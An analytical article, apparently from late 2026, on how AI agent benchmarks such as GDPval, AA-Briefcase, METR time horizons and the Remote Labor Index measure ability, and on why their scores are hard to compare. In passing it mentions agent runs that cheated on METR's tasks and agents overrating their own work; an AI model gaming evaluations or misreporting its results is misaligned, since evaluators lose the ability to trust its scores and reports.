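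| Completion rate | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index | Share of tasks | A pass mark, here a professional's work | 100% |
| Average rubric score | 65%, Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's own work | Share of requirements | A written list | 100% |
| Win-or-tie rate | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro on GDPval (February 2026) | Share of comparisons | A professional's work on the same task | 100% |
| Elo rating | 1,866, Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA | Rating points | Another model, fixed at 1,600 | None |
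| Composite index | 59, Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index | Index points | The benchmarks in the index | Depends on the formula |
| Time horizon | About a working week, GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks | Human working time | Skilled people's times | None, but a suite can't measure far beyond its longest tasks |

A doubled completion rate means the agent finishes twice as many tasks, which is possible only if it started at 50% or below. A doubled rubric score means the agent meets twice as many requirements, though it may still finish none of the tasks. A doubled time horizon means the agent has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people twice as long as before.

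Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two models' ratings, so the ratio between the ratings is meaningless. If every model gained 1,000 points, the predictions would stay the same, but the ratio between models originally rated 1,600 and 800 would fall from 2 to about 1.4.

### Wins and ties against a professional

In OpenAI's version of GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. GPT-4o won or tied 13.7% of the time, and GPT-5 nearly three times as often, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro led with 74%.

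How much better one model looks than another depends on how ties count. Brand and Burnham give separate figures for wins and ties for two versions of GPT-5.2:

| | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 (Xhigh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Ties | 14% | 21% | −7 points |
| Wins and ties | 74% | 71% | 3 points |
| Wins and half of the ties | 67% | 60.5% | 6.5 points |

Brand and Burnham prefer to count wins and ties together because some of the professionals' work leaves little room for improvement. This is reasonable, but a model that always tied would score 100% without ever doing better than a person.

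Ties also mean that a score of 50% doesn't put a model level with the professionals. If two workers are equally good, each wins as often as the other. With a tie rate of *t*, each then has a win-or-tie rate of:

(1 + *t*) / 2

If 14% of comparisons are ties, a second professional of equal skill would score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% is well above that, so the expert graders preferred its work to the professionals' more often than not. Brand and Burnham caution that little is known about how the graders compare the work, and that graders may be judging superficial features instead of thinking like a paying customer.

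### Ratings without a human reference

Artificial Analysis uses GDPval's public tasks in a different way. In its version, GDPval-AA, models work in a shared harness, and a judge compares two models' deliveries without knowing which model made which. In an early version the judge was Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The results of many such comparisons produce Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, the share of comparisons that model A should win against model B, counting a tie as half a win, is:

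expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B*'s rating − *A*'s rating) / 400))

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5, rated 1,866, should win about 82% of its comparisons with that model. It leads the next model, Muse Wonder Full, by only 9 points, so it should win 51% of their comparisons. Each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the two are effectively tied.

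None of this shows how often Opus 5.5 matches a professional. The comparison leaves out the professionals' files, so the best of several bad models could have the same rating as the best of several good ones. Rating those files too would provide a human reference point, as in the Remote Labor Index's Elo ratings.

Ratings from different versions of GDPval-AA aren't comparable either. GPT-5.2 led an early version with 1,428. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1,890 in June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, and Opus 5.5 leads version 2.1 with 1,866. The top rating fell between June and November because the scale changed, not because the best model got worse. The model that anchors the current scale didn't anchor the earlier one.

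### AA-Briefcase: better work or more requirements met

AA-Briefcase, also from Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks and drawing on a large collection of files. Agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes three grades for each submission. The first is the share of rubric requirements it meets, such as using the right evidence and reaching the right conclusion. The other two come from comparing its analytical quality and its presentation with those of another model's submission. An Elo rating combines all three grades.

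When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 had the higher rating, 1,800 to 1,785, although Franzen notes that Fable met the written requirements more often. Opus must therefore have done better on analysis, presentation or both. These invented figures, which put all three grades on one scale and weight them equally, show how that can happen:

| | Requirements | Analysis | Presentation | Combined |
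|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 1,800 | 1,790 | 1,765 | 1,785 |
| Opus 5.5 | 1,780 | 1,800 | 1,820 | 1,800 |

If these were the real figures, a bank that needs correct numbers might prefer Fable, while a consultancy preparing client slides might prefer Opus.

The gap is also small. On the early December leaderboard, Opus has 1,796 points and Fable has 1,781, each with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the order could be due to chance. If the combined rating works like an ordinary Elo rating, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is ahead of both with 1,811.

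The rating also doesn't show how much of the work is good enough to use. At the benchmark's launch, Claude Fable 5 met more requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

### Composite indices

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index currently uses nine, and Franzen reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 points on it. The company replaces benchmarks that have become too easy, so a score of 59 on one version isn't equivalent to 59 on another. In version 4.0, for example, it removed three tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and the replacements included GDPval-AA.

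Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on a single scale, using a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, much like the model of task difficulty described earlier. Readers can then compare two AI models that took different benchmarks, provided that results from enough other AI models link the two sets of benchmarks.

An index is useful for following general progress, because an error in one benchmark has less effect on the total. But two models with the same total can have very different strengths, and a high total doesn't guarantee good work on a particular job, as Hong's tests showed.

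### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability as a length of human working time. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model is estimated to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has three main steps:

1. **Time people on the tasks.** METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates or times from quality checks.
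2. **Run the model.** Each agent makes six runs at every task. Reviewers look for runs that cheated and correct their scores.
3. **Fit a curve.** A logistic curve estimates the chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve, then:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

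When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by *b*. This invented example uses *b* = 0.7:

| Task length for a person | Horizon of 4 hours | Horizon of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |
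| **Average** | **57%** | **69%** |

The horizon has doubled, but the completion rate on a suite with equal numbers of these tasks has risen by only about a fifth. The horizon also depends heavily on the required reliability, as the table shows for the model whose horizon is 4 hours at 50% reliability but only 1 hour at 80%.

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work without help. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% for every task at the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

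METR's human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who already knew the software would often be faster. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that horizons differ greatly between fields.

A tenfold increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that took 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

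### METR's November 2026 update

The latest models are too capable for METR's earlier suite. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents new evidence on abilities that matter for AI research and development. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

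METR had warned that its earlier suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the best models were failing fewer and fewer of the suite's tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Longer tasks help only if someone knows how long people take to complete them, and paying experts to spend weeks on each one is expensive. Even in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times. The November update adds tasks that are estimated to take people far longer.

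Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the estimated time horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried different ways of handling the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is therefore safer to claim that horizons are growing exponentially than that a particular model's horizon is 40 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

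The update also includes work that a program can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Such results are hard to express as a time horizon. If every evaluation design fails, for example, the results don't show the task length at which the success rate would cross 50%.

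In an earlier assessment, made without a precise horizon, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. The judgement may well be right, but it is based on limited evidence and doesn't quantify the step.

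Estimating a horizon from other benchmarks is riskier still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch's index. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The messier work inside the companies probably explains part of the gap, but converting index points to hours could also explain some of it.

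### Why the method fails on freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for the Remote Labor Index, but the method didn't fit because success rates on that benchmark are no lower for projects that take people longer.

Fable 5's automation rate of 15.8% shows how converting a completion rate into the project length at which a model succeeds half the time can produce useless figures. Suppose the model's success rate is 15.8% on projects of the median length, 11.5 hours, and falls by 0.05 in log-odds, or less than one percentage point, each time project length doubles. The success rate then reaches 50% only for projects that take a few millionths of a second. If it instead rises by the same amount with each doubling, it reaches 50% at about 15 million years.

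METR had good reason to expect that the time a task takes humans would predict agents' success in its own suite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) suggests that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. Longer programming tasks usually have more steps, so the risk of failure compounds.

Freelance projects differ in the skills they need as well as in length. The Center points out that transcribing music or testing a real-time game can be quick for a professional but beyond current models, while those models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. Whether a model has the necessary skill can therefore matter more than the number of steps.

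Length may still make projects harder within each category. In this invented example, it does, but the overall success rate stays the same:

| | Short projects | Long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in coding | 80% | 40% |
| Success rate in music | 5% | 0% |
| Share of projects that are coding | 20% | 50% |
| **Overall success rate** | **20%** | **20%** |

Separate curves for each category would show whether this is happening. They would be imprecise for now, because Fable 5 completed only 38 projects in total and the suite has 23 categories.

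The Center's result also weakens one explanation for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. In February 2026, when the top scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, Brand and Burnham attributed the lower score partly to the projects taking humans longer and partly to models' general weakness at multimedia work. If long projects within the suite are no harder than short ones, the kind of work is probably the more important reason.

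### One model on three suites

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several suites. These three give very different impressions of the same model:

| Suite | What the figure counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Average share of objectives met in business software | 60% | 69% |
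| GDP.pdf | Share of attempts that meet every criterion in work with long documents | 27% | 31% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Elo rating for office work | Reference | About 45 points lower |

Astra scored 69% on AutomationBench-AA and 31% on GDP.pdf, but the scores aren't directly comparable because only AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit. On OSWorld 2.0, partial credit alone put Claude Opus 5's score 33 points above its completion rate. A similar effect could account for most of the 38-point gap between Astra's scores. The tasks also differ, since agents operate business software in AutomationBench-AA and reason over documents in GDP.pdf. A count of the tasks Astra fully completed on AutomationBench-AA would help separate the effect of partial credit from the effect of the different tasks.

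Astra scores higher than Sol on the other two suites, but its GDPval-AA rating is 45 points lower, which means it should win about 44% of their comparisons. The grading standard probably contributes to this difference. An agent graded on a fixed list of criteria gains nothing by doing more than the list requires, but a more thorough or better-presented document can win a direct comparison.

Astra's low number of turns fits this explanation. At its highest effort level, it averaged 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. This doesn't prove that Astra's work was less thorough, since an efficient agent may need fewer turns. Also grading the same work against a rubric, as AA-Briefcase does, would show whether Astra missed requirements or only looked worse beside the other models' work.

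## The Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%

Following one benchmark over time avoids the problem of mixed units. These are the Remote Labor Index scores that set a record or appeared beside one, with Scale Labs as the source up to July 2026 and Anthropic for November:

| Reported | Agent | Projects accepted | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.17% |
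| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

The rise would show that agents became much better at this kind of work within about a year only if the tasks and the standard stayed the same, the gaps between scores are too large to be due to chance, and neither a better harness nor training aimed at this test can explain the rise.

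### Who ran the November tests

Anthropic published the November scores in a table comparing Fable 5.2 with other models. The table gives the effort settings, which were High for Fable 5.2 and the highest available for the others. It omits the graders, the time limit and the budget, and refers readers to the model's system card (a long technical report) for the methods.

Several clues suggest that the benchmark's makers were involved. All four scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240, and 230 of those projects are private, so whoever ran the agents had access to the private files. The Center for AI Safety says that Scale Labs runs the human evaluations, and invites developers to get in touch if they want a model tested. In its footnotes, Anthropic says it ran a robotics test internally, but it doesn't say this about the Remote Labor Index. Hinchcliffe also credits the data in a chart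 of the scores to Scale Labs and the Center.

Human evaluators at Scale Labs therefore probably graded the work. It is less clear who ran the agents and whether the limits from July still applied. The table has no score for Gemini 4 Carbon and leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, so another model might do better than 41.3%, the best result among the models tested.

### Why Fable 5 first had 16.1%

Early reports of the July results gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and suspended access three days later because of the US export-control directive. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the suspension left only 218 of the 240 projects to grade. Evaluators accepted 35 of those 218, which gives the 16.1% rate.

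Fable 5's rate would have been 14.6% if it had failed all 22 missing projects, still well ahead of Opus 4.8, and 23.8% if it had passed them all. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported the Center's explanation that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, which made 16.1% a reasonable estimate of the full result.

The later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of 240 projects. If none of the earlier verdicts changed, evaluators accepted three of the last 22. Those runs may have used the version of Fable 5 that returned in July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, but 22 projects are too few for this to have changed the total much.

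### The tasks and the standard

The tasks appear to be the same throughout, since every score is consistent with a suite of 240 projects. The professionals' files used as the standard haven't changed either.

The original tests used three evaluators per project, but Brand and Burnham note that the makers don't state how many judged the later ones. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is to be expected when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. If they each accepted 41.3% at random, they would agree only about 52% of the time. An agreement figure for Fable 5.2's work would therefore be much more informative than one from the early rounds.

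Wrongly accepted projects are unlikely to explain most of the rise, though some well-made fakes may have got past the evaluators. If Fable 5.2 were no better than Fable 5 and deserved only 38 acceptances, evaluators would have wrongly accepted 61 of the other 202 projects, or 30%. That would make them considerably worse than the AI judge that overrated newer models, which wrongly accepted between 12% and 19% of GPT-5.5's bad work.

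### From one hour to 24

The testing conditions did change, and by a lot:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | A basic command line or desktop, or a commercial agent such as Manus | Claude Code or Codex, with added control of the mouse and keyboard |
| Time limit | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Spending cap per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Professional software | Little | More than 30 programs |
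| Review before delivery | None | A critic agent sends work back |

The July agents could also use a powerful graphics processor, an Nvidia A100, for jobs such as rendering and video encoding. The old spending cap probably mattered little, because an average attempt in the first round cost only $2.34. The one-hour limit was more serious, because the projects typically took a professional 11.5 hours.

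The early failures suggest what the new conditions could fix. According to Scale Labs, 45.6% of failed projects had poor, amateurish work, and 35.7% were incomplete, with videos cut short or files missing. Another 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, as when a house changed shape between two views. Some projects failed in more than one way. More time and a critic that opens every file should help with missing and corrupt files, but they are less likely to turn a crude 3D model into a professional one.

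The Center for AI Safety considers the critic especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The center says the critic improves results, but does not report scores both with and without it.

Some evidence suggests that extra time and software weren't enough by themselves. The benchmark's makers told Brand and Burnham that they had installed more software and greatly extended the time limit before testing Claude Opus 4.5. That model completed nine projects, or 3.75%, only three more than Manus had in October. But a weak model may get little from a good harness, so the same improvements could have helped a later model much more.

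The Center set both of July's spending caps high enough for most projects to finish, but this doesn't guarantee that the two models could do equal amounts of work. If Opus 4.8 cost half as much per token as Fable 5, for example, $150 would buy 1.5 times as many Fable 5 tokens as $50 would buy Opus 4.8 tokens.

A dollar cap also allows more work now than it did then. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, and developers charge less for this cached text. Anthropic cut that price by 75% when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Franzen lists the new price as $0.25 per million tokens, so the old price must have been $1. With Fable 5.2, the price is $0.20, and other token prices are 20% lower than before.

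Suppose Fable 5 spent its full $150 on a project, half of it on cached text. The same number of tokens would cost $75 with Fable 5.2 ($15 for cached text and $60 for the rest). With the same $150 cap, Fable 5.2 could do twice as much work, including more revisions in the critic loop.

### How much of the rise came from the models

Nobody has published the full set of tests needed to separate the models from their harnesses. But some models appeared in the same round, which makes it possible to split the rise into steps:

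| Step | Points gained | Rise in log-odds | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus to Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | Harness, software and time |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.7 | Harness, resources and critic |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 7.5 | 0.7 | Spending cap |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | Reporting round, perhaps settings |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 23.3 | 1.2 | Effort level, perhaps other settings |

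Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same harness in July, so most of the 7.5-point difference between them probably comes from the model. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 appear in the same table, and if they also had the same harness and limits, the model accounts for most of their 23.3-point difference. Together, these two steps make up 31 of the 39 points gained since October 2025.

In log-odds, which give more weight than percentage points do to small gains at low rates, the same two steps make up a little under three-fifths of the rise. The first two steps, in which the harness changed considerably, add only 6 percentage points but account for almost two-fifths of the rise in log-odds. Describing the increase as sixteenfold therefore gives a lot of weight to the period when the effects of the model and the harness are hardest to separate.

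The small increase in score from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 suggests that testing conditions didn't improve much between July and November. A much better harness should have raised Fable 5.1's score well above Fable 5's, especially since Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as the better model. This reasoning fails if Fable 5.1's score dates from its release in September and Fable 5.2 later ran under better conditions.

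Running Opus 4.6 in the July harness would be the most useful test for explaining the earlier part of the record. If it still completed about 4% of the projects, the whole increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 would be due to the newer model, and if it completed 8%, the increase would be due to the harness. Testing GPT-5 or another agent from October 2025 with 24 hours and a critic would show how much the new conditions help an older model.

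The reverse test, giving Fable 5.2 only one hour and little software, would be just as useful. It might still complete 30% of the projects, or only 10%. If it completed only 10%, most of its advantage would depend on the new harness, though the record score would still require the better model. Running Fable 5 again alongside Fable 5.2 in November would show whether the conditions had changed since July.

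### Which gaps are larger than chance

With the per-project results unpublished, a paired comparison of two models isn't possible. The intervals below treat each pair of scores as unrelated:

| Comparison | Difference in projects | Difference in points | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 over Manus | 4 | 1.7 | −2 to 5 |
| Fable 5 over Opus 4.8 | 18 | 7.5 | 2 to 13 |
| Fable 5.1 over Fable 5 | 5 | 2.1 | −5 to 9 |
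| Opus 5.5 over GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 0.4 | −7 to 8 |
| Fable 5.2 over Opus 5.5 | 48 | 20.0 | 12 to 28 |

Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison would be most uncertain if the two models had completed entirely different projects, and even then the interval for the lead would run from about 10 to 30 points.

Anthropic's models took first and second place, but Opus 5.5, in second, is effectively tied with GPT-6 Astra. Astra could have come out ahead if evaluators had judged two projects differently.

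Opus 4.6 completed four more projects than Manus, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the available results can't show whether agents improved slowly during the first months or hardly at all.

### Training on similar work

Leaked answers probably don't explain the November jump. Fable 5.2 completed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1, and only ten projects are public. A developer's servers receive the private briefs and input files when its model is tested, but not the professional's finished files, and there is no sign that Fable 5.2 found dozens of the finished files online.

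Training on similar work is more plausible. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects and mentions 3D worlds, hardware parts, animations and videos with sound. These are close to the largest categories in the Remote Labor Index. The company's other results for the two models show a similar pattern:

| Test | Kind of work | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
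| RoboDojo Sim | Controlling simulated robots | 27.6% | 64.9% | 1.6 |
| Chartography | Reading charts | 44.8% | 73.4% | 1.2 |
| **Remote Labor Index** | **Freelance projects** | **17.9%** | **41.3%** | **1.2** |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research | 52.6% | 74.6% | 1.0 |
| AutomationBench | Business software | 31.4% | 51.4% | 0.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Programming | 32.4% | 49.1% | 0.7 |
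| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 65.6% | 74.2% | 0.4 |
| AA-Briefcase | Office documents (rubric score) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 0.2 |

Fable 5.2 improved on all of these tests, so the gain isn't limited to the Remote Labor Index. But the improvements are largest on tests that require vision and spatial understanding, and smallest on office documents. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also lists vision among the areas that improved.

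Log-odds from different tests are only roughly comparable, but the pattern suggests that the same obstacle held back many freelance projects. An agent that can't see that a ring's prongs are crude or that a wall is in the wrong place will keep delivering unacceptable work, however well it writes code. Better vision could make many such projects feasible at once.

If training on 3D design and animation produced this gain, it is a real one for freelance work but needn't extend to legal research.

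The completion rate can also jump without an equally large change in general ability, because a modest gain in quality can lift many deliveries over the pass mark. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scores about 174 on Epoch AI's capability index and GPT-6 Astra about 169, with overlapping margins of error, although Fable 5.2 completes twice as many freelance projects.

### How the testing calendar made a plateau

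For several months in 2026, the benchmark seemed to show that agents had stopped improving. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the rate had "barely moved" by mid-year. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a researcher at Scale AI who worked on the benchmark, noted that scores were still below 5% after six months and said, "I wouldn’t expect to see a rapid jump."

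This was a fair description of the published scores. The record of 4.17% was already public on 13 February, when Brand and Burnham cited it, and no higher score appeared until July. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had both come out by June, so for at least part of the plateau, better agents existed but had no published scores.

Testing in batches can turn steady progress into a plateau and a leap, as in this invented example:

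| | January | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent available | 4% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Best published score | 4% | 4% | 4% | 13% |

The completion rate of the available agents rises by about half every two months. Someone who sees only the published scores would think the rate stayed flat until July and then more than tripled.

The makers test models in batches because, as Scale Labs acknowledges, human evaluation is too slow and expensive for frequent tests. Three evaluators each spend up to 20 minutes on each of 240 projects, so grading one model can take 240 hours. Running the agent can cost up to $12,000 at $50 per project, or $36,000 at $150.

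The new models and the new harness also arrived together in July. If the Center had introduced the harness in the spring, with Opus 4.6, part of the jump might have appeared earlier, in an older model's score.

Dating each score by the model's release makes the curve smoother, but a large jump remains. Fable 5, released in June, scored 15.8%. Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 17.9%, and Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 41.3%. The choice of dates can explain much of the apparent leap in July, but not the 23-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which came out ten weeks apart.

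New models don't always improve on older ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, less than several older agents, according to The Decoder. Such results don't appear in the record, which includes only the best score to date.

From October 2025 to November 2026, the best completion rate doubled about every three months. Hinchcliffe warns against extending that pace to 2030, since the rate can't go above 100%. It could double only once more, to about 83%.

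### From 41.3% of projects to remote work

The suite leaves out many kinds of freelance projects and all ordinary employment, so the 41.3% score doesn't show that AI can do 41.3% of remote work, even if most of the rise reflects better agents. Suppose the kinds of projects in the suite make up half of a freelance market, and Fable 5.2 completes 41.3% of that half. Its rate for the whole market could be anywhere from 21%, if it completes nothing in the other half, to 71%, if it completes everything.

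The direction of the error isn't obvious, because the Remote Labor Index excludes both writing projects that AI already did well and projects that require talking to a client. The published November scores also don't include the share of money or working hours that the 99 accepted projects represent.

In July, when the best score was 15.8%, the Center for AI Safety acknowledged that agents still fell short on most projects, but argued that because the suite is so varied, the trend "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing". Epoch AI's reviewers, Brand and Burnham, were more cautious, noting that remote labour includes far more than the benchmark covers.

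These readings are partly compatible, since a narrow sample can still show that progress is fast. But the trend may also be specific to the sample. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the rate on freelance projects more than doubled, while the rubric score on AA-Briefcase's office work rose by less than 5 points. Partial credit explains part of that difference, but the difference is still a reason not to assume that office work is being automated as fast as 3D design.

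Fable 5.2 also fell short in Hong's tests of office work, although 99 of its freelance projects were accepted. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, including that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models to score well on them.

In software development, where people have used agents heavily, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. To release software, people also have to decide what to build, review the changes, test the product and fix what goes wrong.

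A large gain in one part of a job can become a small gain overall. Suppose coding takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which is a rise of 180%. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole job takes 77% of the original time, so the same team can produce about 30% more releases. The study's figures don't show that coding takes 36% of the work, and more activity isn't the same as faster work. But a freelance project can have a similar structure. If an agent makes an animation in an hour, the client still has to work out what they want, check the result and decide whether to use it.
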